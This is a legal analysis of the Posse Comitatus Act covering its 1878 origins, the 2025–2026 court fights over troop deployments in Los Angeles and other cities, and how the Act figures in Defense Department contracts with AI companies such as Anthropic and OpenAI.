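# The Posse Comitatus Act as a check on domestic use of military AI

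## What the Act forbids and what it allows, 1878 to 2024

The Posse Comitatus Act, a United States criminal statute of 1878, forbids anyone to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law inside the country unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. *Posse comitatus* is Latin for "the power of the county", meaning the people a sheriff could summon to chase outlaws or put down a riot. The Act is named for one of the things it bans, filling such a posse with soldiers. Because it is the main legal barrier to American troops doing police work, any question about military AI at home starts with the Act, whether the AI is software that watches people or machines that patrol among them.

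### The text

The Act's current wording, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, begins with "whoever". The offence is using troops, so a civilian official who calls them out can commit it, as can an officer who sends them. In a 2004 case, the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court treated it as undisputed that a United States Attorney had "used" an Army captain by appointing the captain to help investigate and try a civilian case. The court left open whether an exception covered the appointment.

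The use must also be willful. In 1878 the Senate wanted to punish only "willful and knowing" violations, the House bill had no such limit, and the negotiators settled on "willful" without explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) describes the later case law as conflicting and considers a conviction unlikely for anything less than deliberate disregard of the law. If that is right, an official who relied in good faith on a government lawyer's advice would be hard to convict even if the advice was wrong.

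The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 originally covered only the Army. When Congress moved the Act into the criminal code in 1956, it also named the Air Force, which had begun as part of the Army. Defense Department rules held the Navy and Marine Corps to much the same standard, but breaking a department rule is not a crime. An amendment of December 27, 2021 added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force to the Act.

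The Act forbids anyone to use these forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The words "or otherwise" rule out the argument that soldiers are acting as ordinary citizens. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, with or without a fine.

The last element is the exception for uses "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress", a compromise whose meaning remains unsettled. The House bill allowed exceptions only where a statute expressly made them. The Senate wanted to allow anything the Constitution authorized, expressly or not. The final text kept the House's "expressly" and the Senate's "Constitution", and each chamber's negotiator reported back that his side had won. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* argues that no constitutional exception exists, because no clause of the Constitution expressly empowers a president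 to enforce the law with troops. The executive branch has long disagreed, claiming an emergency authority for commanders facing sudden large-scale disorder and, at times, a "protective power" to guard federal property, staff and functions.

### Why Congress passed it

Distrust of soldiers acting as police predates the United States. *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) begins with the more than 2,000 troops Britain sent to Massachusetts in the late 1760s to put down resistance to its taxes. On March 5, 1770, some of them fired on a crowd in Boston and killed five colonists. The Declaration of Independence later accused the king of making the military "independent of and superior to the civil power". The Constitution made the president commander in chief but gave Congress the power to provide for calling out the militia to enforce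 federal law.

The practice that the Act ended developed around slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act allowed federal marshals to summon bystanders to help recapture people who had escaped. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing declared that those bystanders included soldiers, even in organized units under their own officers, which let marshals call out the Army without going through the president. During Reconstruction, when Washington oversaw the defeated southern states after the Civil War, regular troops routinely served in posses, particularly during election disorders, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Posse Comitatus Act*. This took them out of the military chain of command and often put them on one side of a local dispute.

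During the presidential election of 1876, federal troops stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that newly enfranchised former slaves could vote. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, won narrowly after disputed counts in those states. Democrats controlled the House, and they attached a clause to the Army's funding bill that would have barred the use of troops to support either side's claim to a state government. The Republican Senate refused it, and the session ended with no money for the Army. When the funding next came up, in 1878, the House attached the posse comitatus clause, and the Senate accepted it with small changes.

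William Kimmel of Maryland, who introduced the measure, warned that the danger went beyond marshals misusing soldiers. Kimmel argued that local officials were already getting troops from generals on request, and that the same could happen in every district. In one district after another, a president could appoint a political ally as an assistant revenue collector and put reluctant commanders under that person's orders, until the White House controlled the whole Army. The president could then provoke resistance and "in the name of order substitute his will for law".

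Many of the Act's supporters also wanted to end federal protection of Black voters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California enforced the Act in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), but the judge conceded that Kimmel's principles were not the Southern Democrats' only motive or even their main one. The judge described the vote as in many ways a referendum on whether Black Americans could vote in the South. Nunn (2024), in *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*, likewise describes Congress as making sure that the Army would not interfere with Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation and disenfranchisement then taking shape. Some members objected at the time, including Representative Philips, who told the House that the troops had left too soon if they had left before every man, white and black, was safe and truly free.

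It was soon unclear whether the Act restrained presidents, as Kimmel had hoped it would. When President Chester Arthur asked for relief from it to fight lawlessness in Arizona, the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that he did not need any. The committee believed Congress had meant to stop marshals from borrowing soldiers, not to stop a president from using the Army under its own commanders. The military jurist William Winthrop also thought the new law's reach was limited, because a president facing organized resistance could always invoke the Insurrection Act.

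### What counts as executing the laws

Read literally, the phrase "execute the laws" could cover a soldier delivering the mail. Courts have narrowed it, mostly in cases that grew out of the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where the military lent equipment and advice to federal officers. They now look for any of three things:

- troops exercise power over civilians that is "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", which is to say that they direct people, forbid them things or force them;
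- troops take a direct and active part in enforcing the law;
- military work pervades the work of the civilian authorities.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these as different ways of asking whether the military enforced the law or actively helped enforce it, or whether its part was too indirect to violate the Act. In *United States v. Yunis* (1991), the appeals court for the District of Columbia found the Navy's role permissible. The Navy had housed and transported a prisoner in FBI custody, which the court considered passive help.

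A Florida court reached the opposite conclusion in *Taylor v. State* in 1994. Navy investigators suspected a sailor of homicide, a matter for the civilian police. They obtained authority to arrest him on the pretext of unauthorized absence and travelled to Virginia to interview and watch his family. They questioned him about the killings, seized his clothes and then delivered him to the civilian authorities in Jacksonville. The court found that the Navy had permeated the early stages of the case, but it still admitted the evidence. In 2015, a federal appeals court reached similar conclusions on both points in *United States v. Dreyer*, about a Navy agent's search of civilian computers. In all these cases the judges applied the parallel rules that then covered the Navy, using the same tests.

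According to the Congressional Research Service, the vast majority of courts that applied the tests found no violation. Few courts have applied them, and in 2025 Newsday quoted Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, as saying there is "no authoritative precedent on exactly where these lines are". Most of the detail therefore comes from the Defense Department. Its 2013 instruction bars troops who are helping the police from making arrests, questioning suspects, collecting evidence, controlling crowds or traffic, staffing checkpoints, or carrying out surveillance or pursuit of people, vehicles and transactions. That list is much clearer than the case law, but it is department policy, which the department can change.

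Courts do not apply the Act to work that troops do for a military purpose, such as keeping order on a base, even if the police benefit. Judges disagree about how closely the work must be connected to the armed forces. Some accept a logical link, while others require a specific one. Mirasola, in *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*, criticizes the Justice Department's version of this doctrine. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, set it out in 1989, citing only Defense Department regulations from the 1980s.

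### The Insurrection Act

Nunn counts 26 statutes that expressly let the military enforce the law in particular circumstances. Some are relics, such as those protecting federal timber in Florida and claims to guano islands. The most important is the Insurrection Act, 10 U.S.C. §§ 251–255, which dates from 1807 and replaced a 1792 law, as Protect Democracy's *The Insurrection Act, explained* notes. It gives a president three ways to deploy troops domestically.

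Under Section 251, a state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for help against an insurrection, and the president decides whether to send it. George H. W. Bush used this route in Los Angeles in 1992, when riots followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten the motorist Rodney King. Some in the newly federalized California National Guard believed that the Posse Comitatus Act now barred them from police work, although the Insurrection Act had lifted that bar. In another misunderstanding, two police officers took seven Marines to a domestic violence call, where an officer shouted "Cover me", meaning that the Marines should raise their weapons and be ready. They took it as a request for suppressing fire and shot more than 200 bullets into the house, though nobody died.

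The president can invoke section 252 without a state's request. The president alone decides whether obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the ordinary courts. In 1894 Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago during the railroad strikes, although the governor of Illinois objected.

Section 253 applies when violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional protections and the state cannot or will not protect them, or when the violence obstructs federal law. Here too the president decides, without the state's consent. Dwight Eisenhower relied on sections 252 and 253 in 1957, when he sent part of the 101st Airborne Division to Little Rock so that nine Black students could attend a previously white high school. He also federalized the whole Arkansas National Guard, taking control of it from the governor, who had used it to keep the students out.

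On every route, the president must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, but presidents have not always done so. In 1919 and 1920, troops intervened in 29 labor disputes and other disturbances without a proclamation, under a wartime policy that let local officials apply directly to the Army.

How far the conditions bind a president is disputed. Nunn thinks the discretion is almost boundless, and the Supreme Court's 1849 decision in *Luther v. Borden* supports that view, since it left the president to judge whether an emergency justified a state's request for troops. The California court in *Newsom v. Trump* found "meaningful guardrails" in the same text, because each route requires either a request from the state or a finding that ordinary enforcement has failed. The Office of Legal Counsel itself advised in 2008 that there must be an actual obstruction of federal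 law or a breakdown in a state's ability to protect federal rights. The conditions are real, but the president who wants the troops is also the first to decide whether they are met, and a president acting as Kimmel feared would have an obvious reason to decide that they are.

### Lending soldiers' tools to the police

A president can give the police military help even without an insurrection. In 1981 Congress passed the first of the statutes now at 10 U.S.C. §§ 271–284, both to settle doubts raised by the Wounded Knee cases and to bring the military into the fight against drugs. Representative Harold Sawyer complained that commanders were holding back for fear of prosecution under the Act. The Pentagon was reluctant, and four years later Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called using the military for such work "pretty absurd".

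These laws allow the armed forces to give police information they pick up during military operations, and encourage them to consider police needs when planning those operations. The armed forces may also lend equipment, train officers to use it, and give expert advice. In some circumstances, especially drug cases, they may supply people to maintain and operate the equipment. The defense authorization act for 1991 added a longer list of permitted support for counterdrug work, now in section 284, which includes aerial and ground reconnaissance, intelligence analysis, and building command centers and computer networks.

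Section 275 sets the limit by requiring the Secretary of Defense to write regulations that keep service members from taking a direct part in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity, unless another law authorizes it. How much that excludes depends on what counts as a "search". In 1991 the Drug Enforcement Administration wanted military infrared sensors to look for drug production on private property, and the Office of Legal Counsel approved. It reasoned that Congress had meant to bar, at most, searches involving physical contact with people or their property. On that view, a military aircraft can scan a house for the police without "searching" it under section 275, although the scan might still be a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

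Lawyers have never settled whether these statutes are exceptions to the Act or only describe help that was already lawful. The Brennan Center for Justice points out that the distinction between supporting the police and joining them has made military involvement routine in some places, especially along the Mexican border.

### The National Guard and others outside the Act

The National Guard descends from the state militias. Whether the Act applies to its members depends on who commands them. On state active duty they work for their governor at the state's expense, and the Act does not apply. When a president federalizes them, under the Insurrection Act or section 12406 of Title 10, they become part of the federal forces and the Act applies.

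Title 32 status falls between state and federal control. The federal government pays for the mission and may request it, but the governor keeps command, at least formally, so the Act does not apply. Mirasola traces this arrangement to the drug war, when a defense act for 1989 let the Pentagon fund governors who used their Guard against trafficking. A later provision, 32 U.S.C. § 502(f), covers in general terms missions requested by the president or the Secretary of Defense. The first Trump administration used Title 32 in the summer of 2020 to bring Guard troops from the states into Washington during the Black Lives Matter protests. The practical limit is that a governor must agree to send troops.

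The District of Columbia has no governor, and its National Guard answers to the president at all times. The Justice Department concluded in 1989 that the Act applies to the D.C. Guard only when a president formally calls it into federal service, as with a state's Guard. It added that the District's code allows the Guard to help civil authorities enforce the law. Angeloni and Tremitiere disagree, arguing that permanent presidential command brings the D.C. Guard under the Act. On the Justice Department's reading, a president can put Guard soldiers on police duty in the capital without invoking the Insurrection Act or asking any governor.

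The Act has never covered some other forces. The Coast Guard is a military service, but Congress gave it its own police powers. The Act's text does not cover civilian federal agents, including those of the FBI, the Marshals Service and the immigration and border agencies, however heavily armed they are. At Wounded Knee, military advisers talked the Nixon administration out of sending troops, and about 350 federal officers went instead, including a paramilitary group from the Marshals Service.

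It is less clear whether the Act covers the Defense Department's own civilian staff and contractors. The 2013 instruction holds them to the department's restrictions when they support its components. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, does not regard civilian employees as "part of" the armed forces, which would leave them outside the criminal ban.

### The record of prosecutions

Only the Justice Department can bring charges under the Act, and Nunn describes the department as unwilling to do so. Other remedies are limited because several courts have held that people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act itself, and most judges admit evidence that the military helped to gather unlawfully. The Congressional Research Service attributes compliance mainly to the military's own restraint.

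It found signs of two prosecutions, both soon after 1878, and no confirmed conviction. The documented case began in Texas, where a deputy marshal named Walter Johnson arrested men suspected of running illegal stills, using blank warrants he filled in on the spot. State officials freed the men and arrested Johnson. He then got soldiers of the 10th Cavalry to help him seize both the suspects and the officials who had freed them. In 1879 a grand jury indicted the two officers who had provided the troops, Captain Nolan and Lieutenant Henry Flipper, the first Black graduate of West Point. A jury acquitted Nolan in 1881, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Flipper.

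The evidence for another prosecution is Flipper's autobiography. In it, Nolan pleads guilty for both men, over prisoners held overnight at Fort Elliott, and each pays a one-dollar fine. No contemporary account supports the story, and the book leaves out the acquittal, so there was probably only one set of indictments.

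## The troop deployments of 2025 and 2026 in court

Before 2025, courts had mostly applied the Posse Comitatus Act to small episodes, such as a prisoner on a Navy ship or one agent searching computers. *Newsom v. Trump*, the fullest test of the Act so far, involved thousands of troops working across southern California on the orders of the president and the Secretary of Defense.

### How the troops came to Los Angeles

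On June 6, 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began a series of raids in Los Angeles, and protests followed. Some protesters threw concrete at federal officers and tried to batter down a garage gate with dumpsters. The next day others threw a Molotov cocktail and burned a vehicle. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), local police kept control throughout, and the only recorded injury to an officer over the two days occurred when a thrown object struck the officer's wrist.

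President Trump federalized National Guard troops on June 7 under section 12406 of Title 10, which covers invasion, rebellion, and cases where the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He did not invoke the Insurrection Act, which would have lifted the ban on police work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 2,000 members of the California Guard that night and 2,000 more two days later, and sent about 700 Marines.

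California sued on June 9, arguing that Trump had no power to take the Guard from its governor and that the troops were breaking the Act. Judge Charles Breyer agreed about the Guard on June 12, but saw no likely violation of the Act at that point. A week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order. It held that courts could ask only whether a president had a colorable, good-faith basis for using section 12406. In October the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the matter, with Judge Ronald Gould dissenting. The judges who suspended the order did not rule on the Act. Missoula Current quoted them as saying that disputes over how the troops were being deployed "are not before us". Breyer held a three-day trial on those disputes in August and ruled on September 2.

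### Twelve forbidden functions become eight

The Army initially held the ordinary understanding of the law. At a briefing on June 7, William Harrington, a deputy chief of staff who had taught the military's course on supporting civil authorities, told commanders that federalized Guard troops could not enforce the law, and everyone present agreed. The training slides for Task Force 51, which ran the deployment, listed twelve functions that the Act prohibits.

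Four of the twelve prohibited activities appeared in red: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Instructors told the troops that a "constitutional exception" allowed these four when the purpose was to protect federal property, personnel or functions. According to trial testimony, this instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department, and at first nobody put it in writing. On June 23 Hegseth signed a memorandum that allowed troops to control crowds, set up perimeters, and temporarily detain and briefly search people wherever federal staff were working.

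On June 10, a representative of U.S. Army North also emailed civilian agencies advice on how to word their requests for troops. The representative advised them to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". If an activity could not be turned into a "protection" term, the representative wrote, "then we cannot perform it". The department never told the agencies what "protection" meant.

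The troops also had orders to report violations of the Act, and none reported any. The lack of reports is weak evidence that they complied, because their superiors had told them the four disputed functions were lawful.

### What the troops did

Task Force 51 answered 64 requests for assistance. Its troops carried live ammunition and accompanied ICE on roughly 75% of its enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles through mid-July. Some wore body armor that hid their names, and their uniforms looked much like the camouflage that some ICE agents wore. At trial, neither the task force's commander, Major General Scott Sherman, nor a local ICE director who was a veteran could tell whether several people in photographs were soldiers or agents.

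Some of the missions had little to do with the protests. On June 18 more than 300 troops drove over 140 miles to Mecca to support about 200 federal agents raiding a marijuana farm. They formed a perimeter with riot shields and military vehicles, although the Army knew of no specific threat. At another farm, in Carpinteria, troops blocked a road so that the agencies would not have to use more of their own people, which would have slowed the raid. A local official filmed them turning away a woman with a megaphone. During a raid in Camarillo the same day, by contrast, agents called for troops only after crowds had thrown rocks and damaged vehicles.

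In early July about 80 troops took part in Operation Excalibur, in which federal agents marched across MacArthur Park in Los Angeles while soldiers in military vehicles waited at its edge and at traffic control points. The planners described its aim as a "show of presence". They rated the risk of not doing it as low, and the only harm they could name was that the public might think less of federal responsiveness. They had first wanted to hold it on Father's Day, with military vehicles on the boulevard that runs through the park. Sherman objected that the park would be full of people and that the planned helicopters would draw hostile crowds. Gregory Bovino, a Homeland Security chief, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. The objection led to a new date and new positions for the vehicles, but Hegseth approved the operation on the third attempt. Breyer thought the episode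 was relevant to the state of mind of the officers who have to make sure the Act is followed.

Breyer found that troops exercised compulsory power over the public through blockades, perimeters and shows of force, and that troops in such numbers pervaded the agencies' work. Either finding is enough to establish a violation under the tests courts use. A Marine had also put a veteran in flex cuffs for about 25 minutes outside a federal building, which looks more like an arrest than anything else in the record. Breyer considered this incident too isolated to violate the Act, since the Marine asked no questions and handed the man to federal officers when they arrived. He based his ruling instead on a policy that senior officials had ordered and repeated for months.

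### The government's defenses

The government argued that section 12406 is itself an act of Congress that authorizes law enforcement, so troops called up under it fall outside the ban. Breyer replied that he knew of no one except the government's lawyers in the case who had ever made this argument. The Defense Department's own list of exceptions did not include section 12406. He added that the argument would have defeated the Act from the start. In 1878, a president could have declared himself unable to enforce Black citizens' voting rights in the South, called up the militia under the section's predecessor, and kept using troops to enforce the law. Combined with the Ninth Circuit's deferential test, the argument would also let a president cite widespread tax avoidance to send soldiers to enforce the tax laws.

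The government also made a broader defense, claiming a protective power based on the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Breyer, like the Brennan Center, thought the word "expressly" in the Act ruled this out. He relied most on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In that case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and cited the ban on using the Army to execute general laws as an example of Congress setting limits.

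Two older Supreme Court cases supported the government. *In re Neagle* (1890) freed a deputy marshal whom California had charged with murder for shooting a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice. The Court remarked in passing that a president could surely guard the mail with soldiers or marshals. *In re Debs* (1895) arose from the Pullman railway strike, and the Court wrote that the Army was at the nation's service "to compel obedience to its laws". Breyer answered that Neagle was not a soldier and that the Court never mentioned the Act in his case. He noted that *Debs* concerned the powers of the federal government as a whole, and that nobody had asked the Court whether the president could send troops. These distinctions are fair, but both opinions still contain passages that assume a president may use soldiers this way.

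Breyer also considered a 1971 memo by William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, that approved using troops to stop antiwar demonstrators from keeping federal employees away from work. Breyer agreed with the memo's conclusion that this would not be law enforcement, but he refused to read it as recognizing a power that overrides the Act. He reasoned that almost any federal employee faces some risk, so such a power would let soldiers accompany tax collectors and workplace inspectors. He held that even if a protective exception existed, it would not cover troops who outnumbered the agents at a quiet farm or who were there to save time.

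Breyer held that the defendants acted willfully because they knew they were ordering work their own slides prohibited, and that it made no difference whether they believed an exception applied. This is probably the least secure part of the ruling. In a footnote he accepted that a willful act usually means one done with "knowledge that his conduct was unlawful", which is hard to square with ignoring a sincere belief that the conduct was lawful. Criminal enforcement was not at issue, as he also noted, so a court might rule differently in a prosecution.

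### An injunction to obey a criminal law

Finally, the government argued that no court could issue an injunction to enforce the Act, because it is a criminal statute and the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* earlier in 2025 that judges may grant only the kinds of orders that courts traditionally gave. Breyer answered that courts have long ordered officials to stop illegal acts. He also used *Debs* against the government, since the Supreme Court had upheld an injunction in that case against conduct that was also criminal, on the ground that the injured party had no other adequate remedy. He reasoned that if only prosecutors could enforce the Act, the executive branch would be enforcing it against itself, and he found it illogical to suppose that the Congress of 1878 had wanted that.

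California still had to show that the violations had harmed it. Breyer rejected its claims about police overtime, lost business and public fear as either too vague or not traceable to violations of the Act. But he accepted that soldiers doing police work had intruded on the state's police power. A state can bring that kind of claim, but it would not obviously help a person whom troops had stopped or watched.

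The injunction was narrow. It bound Hegseth and the Defense Department, but not Trump, because courts may lack the power to enjoin a president's official acts. It covered only Guard members then deployed in California and other troops already sent there, and barred them from executing the laws unless a valid exception applied. The 300 Guard members who remained in Los Angeles could stay and protect federal buildings. Breyer described the order as essentially requiring the department to follow its own unedited training materials.

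Judge Charles Breyer suspended his injunction until September 12. By the week after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit had paused the injunction while it considered a longer stay, the California Attorney General's Office reported. The government's appeal, No. 25-5553, proceeded separately from the litigation over federalizing the National Guard.

### Trump v. Illinois

That fight had meanwhile spread to other states. In October 2025 Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the federalization of Oregon's Guard. The administration then tried to send California's troops to Portland instead, but she blocked this as well, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta* (2025). The same weekend Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard for Chicago and brought in Guard troops from Texas. A district judge stopped both moves, an appeals court let the troops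 remain federalized but not deploy, and the government asked the Supreme Court to step in.

The U.S. Supreme Court refused on December 23 in a short unsigned order, *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), which depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in section 12406. The government took the term to mean civilian agents such as ICE officers. The Court concluded that it probably means the regular military, so a president must be unable to execute the laws *with the military* before he can call up the Guard under that clause. The Court reasoned that this requirement makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute the laws, and the Posse Comitatus Act makes such cases exceptional. A president therefore probably needs an exception to the Act before he can federalize the Guard on this ground.

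Trump had not invoked any statute that provides an exception to the Act. The government relied instead on a claimed presidential power to protect federal staff and property. But it had long maintained that the Act does not forbid such protection because it does not count as executing the laws. The Court reasoned that if protective work is not executing the laws under the Act, it is hard to see how it could be under section 12406.

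The order gave the Act practical force it had rarely had, because it limited a president's access to troops before the troops did anything. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that section 12406 is an exception to the Act. But the Court ruled only on what was "likely" at a preliminary stage. It did not decide whether the protective power exists, what it covers, or whether judges may review a president's findings.

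Four justices did not join this reasoning. Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result only because Trump had not determined that the regular military was unable to do the job. He worried that the order would keep the president from calling the Guard if, for example, a mob were about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia and no regular troops were close enough to help. He also pointed out that the order left the Insurrection Act and the protective power untouched, so it could lead to more use of regular soldiers in American cities.

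Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, would have let the deployment go ahead. He described more than 30 injured officers, vehicles rammed on a public road, and local police who did not come when called. He objected that Illinois had given up the "regular forces" argument in the lower courts. On the text, he argued that a person can be "unable" to do something because the law forbids it, as when a driver with a suspended license is unable to drive to work. He also thought the majority's reading was backward, since it would let Guard members arrest immigrants but not shield officers from attack. Finally, he cited a statute in which Congress said the Act is not a complete barrier when a president must respond to a serious emergency. That statute is one of the better arguments for some inherent presidential power, and Breyer's ruling does not address it.

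In a footnote, Alito went further and doubted that the Act covers the federalized Guard, because the Act's list of services does not include it. The officers who ran the Los Angeles deployment had all assumed that the Act did cover it. If the Court adopted Alito's view, a president who lawfully took control of the Guard would have a large force that the Act did not restrain.

Neil Gorsuch also dissented, on narrower grounds. He listed the questions he would leave for later, including when, if ever, the Constitution permits the professional military to enforce the law within the United States.

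### The Ninth Circuit's second look

The Los Angeles deployment was already ending when the Supreme Court issued its order. On December 10, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had issued a new preliminary injunction over the Guard. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the troops left the streets after the Ninth Circuit refused to pause the part of the injunction covering their deployment, and the administration gave up the continued federalization after the Illinois decision.

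On October 23, 2026, a split Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the original federalization had been illegal. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reported that the majority found a violation of the separation of powers. A press release from California's governor, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quoted the court as saying that the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles was not even "a colorable assessment". Breyer had feared that a test of colorable good faith would let almost any claim through, but the president failed it in this case. The law professor Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, expected little immediate effect because the troops had gone home months before. He valued the decision for confirming that courts can review such orders and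 owe the president only limited deference.

The ruling does not settle what the Act forbids. It came in the appeal (No. 25-3727) from Breyer's June 2025 order, which had granted California no relief under the Act. The ruling therefore neither confirmed nor rejected his September findings about blockades, perimeters and crowd control.

### Washington and the border

Two other disputes concern places where the president does not need section 12406. In August 2025 Hegseth announced that Guard troops in Washington would "stand with their law enforcement partners", and said the Guard had done the same in Los Angeles. The District of Columbia sued. In November Judge Jia Cobb ruled the deployment unlawful, but the appeals court let it continue and heard argument in October 2026. If the courts accept the Justice Department's view that the Act does not cover the District's Guard in its ordinary status,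 the reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* would be of little use in the capital, because the president would not need to federalize any troops.

Since April 2025, the administration has placed strips of land along the Mexican border under military control and treated them as parts of military bases. Anyone who crosses the border there can also be trespassing on a base. In September 2026, news organizations reported on a Justice Department memo about military arrests of migrants in these areas. Soldiers are usually allowed to keep order on a base, but that rule is hard to apply here because the government took over the land largely to stop migrants, and the military purpose is difficult to separate from law enforcement.

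Both sides could use Breyer's ruling. The government could point to his finding that a Marine did not break the Act by briefly holding a veteran in flex cuffs at a federal building before handing the veteran over. But Breyer excused that detention because it was isolated, and he warned that law enforcement is not exempt from the Act just because officials can describe it as protecting property. If soldiers detained migrants every day under a standing policy, those detentions would be much more like the operations he condemned.

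## AI contracts and military surveillance under the Act

The 2025 lawsuits concerned soldiers on streets and farms. In early 2026, the Act appeared in a software contract after the Department of Defense and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, disagreed over how the military could use the company's models.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

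In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

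The department's chief technology officer argued that a contract did not need to bar mass surveillance because law and policy already did. The department never said that it wanted to spy on Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* objects that the officer's argument depends on what counts as surveillance, and that the department does not count the data it buys. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, called the existing policies sufficient and attributed the dispute to "personalities and politics".

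### What OpenAI's clause adds

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement with the Department of War on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints part of the contract, which allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law".

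The wording is odd because the Act does not permit anything, so the clause presumably allows whatever the Act does not prohibit. That includes police work under the Insurrection Act and, on the executive branch's reading, anything under the protective power. If the Los Angeles task force had asked the model to plan its roadblock at the Carpinteria farm, the department's lawyers could have approved the request on the same theory under which troops performed four of the twelve forbidden functions.

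The clause still adds a little. The Act punishes only willful violations, while the clause has no such limit. The clause also restricts what the system does regardless of who uses it, so it may cover the department's civilian staff, whom the Office of Legal Counsel places outside the criminal ban. It also gives OpenAI, and not only the Justice Department, a reason to object. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that contractors usually cannot end a contract when the government is in breach, although some types of agreement allow it. OpenAI would also have to find out about a breach that happened on a classified network.

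OpenAI says later changes in the law would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a specialist in national security law, calls this a highly non-standard reading. The printed text gives the post some support, since it attaches a date only to the directive on autonomous weapons.

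Even if OpenAI is right, locking in the law as it stood at signing does little for this clause, because the Insurrection Act was already in force. A president who invokes that act changes no statute and only uses an exception that the contract included from the start. Locking in the surveillance ban in the department's 2013 instruction would be more useful, because the department can rewrite that instruction. The law enforcement clause does not mention the instruction.

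OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract's wording: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety systems around them, and staff with security clearances stay involved. The cloud restriction mainly concerns weapons, and according to the guest post, a model in a data center could still steer a drone much as a remote pilot does. The restriction makes almost no difference to surveillance, which is done in data centers anyway. The safety systems could matter a great deal, because a filter that blocked requests to sort Americans by their politics would work whatever the lawyers had decided. But OpenAI has not published a term that lets its filters block a lawful request, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

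On March 2 the parties added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. These terms probably restrain the department more than the clause that names the Act, because the government regards buying such data as legal.

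Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, welcomed the additions but questioned two words in them, "intentionally" and "deliberate". When agencies buy data in bulk, they treat the Americans in it as incidental. U.S. Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching through it afterward. On that view, an analyst could repeatedly query the model about Americans without conducting surveillance.

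### The other companies, and Anthropic in court

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) listed seven companies on May 1, and Just Security later listed all eight. The phrase does not name the Act, but "lawful" covers both the Act's restrictions and all of its exceptions.

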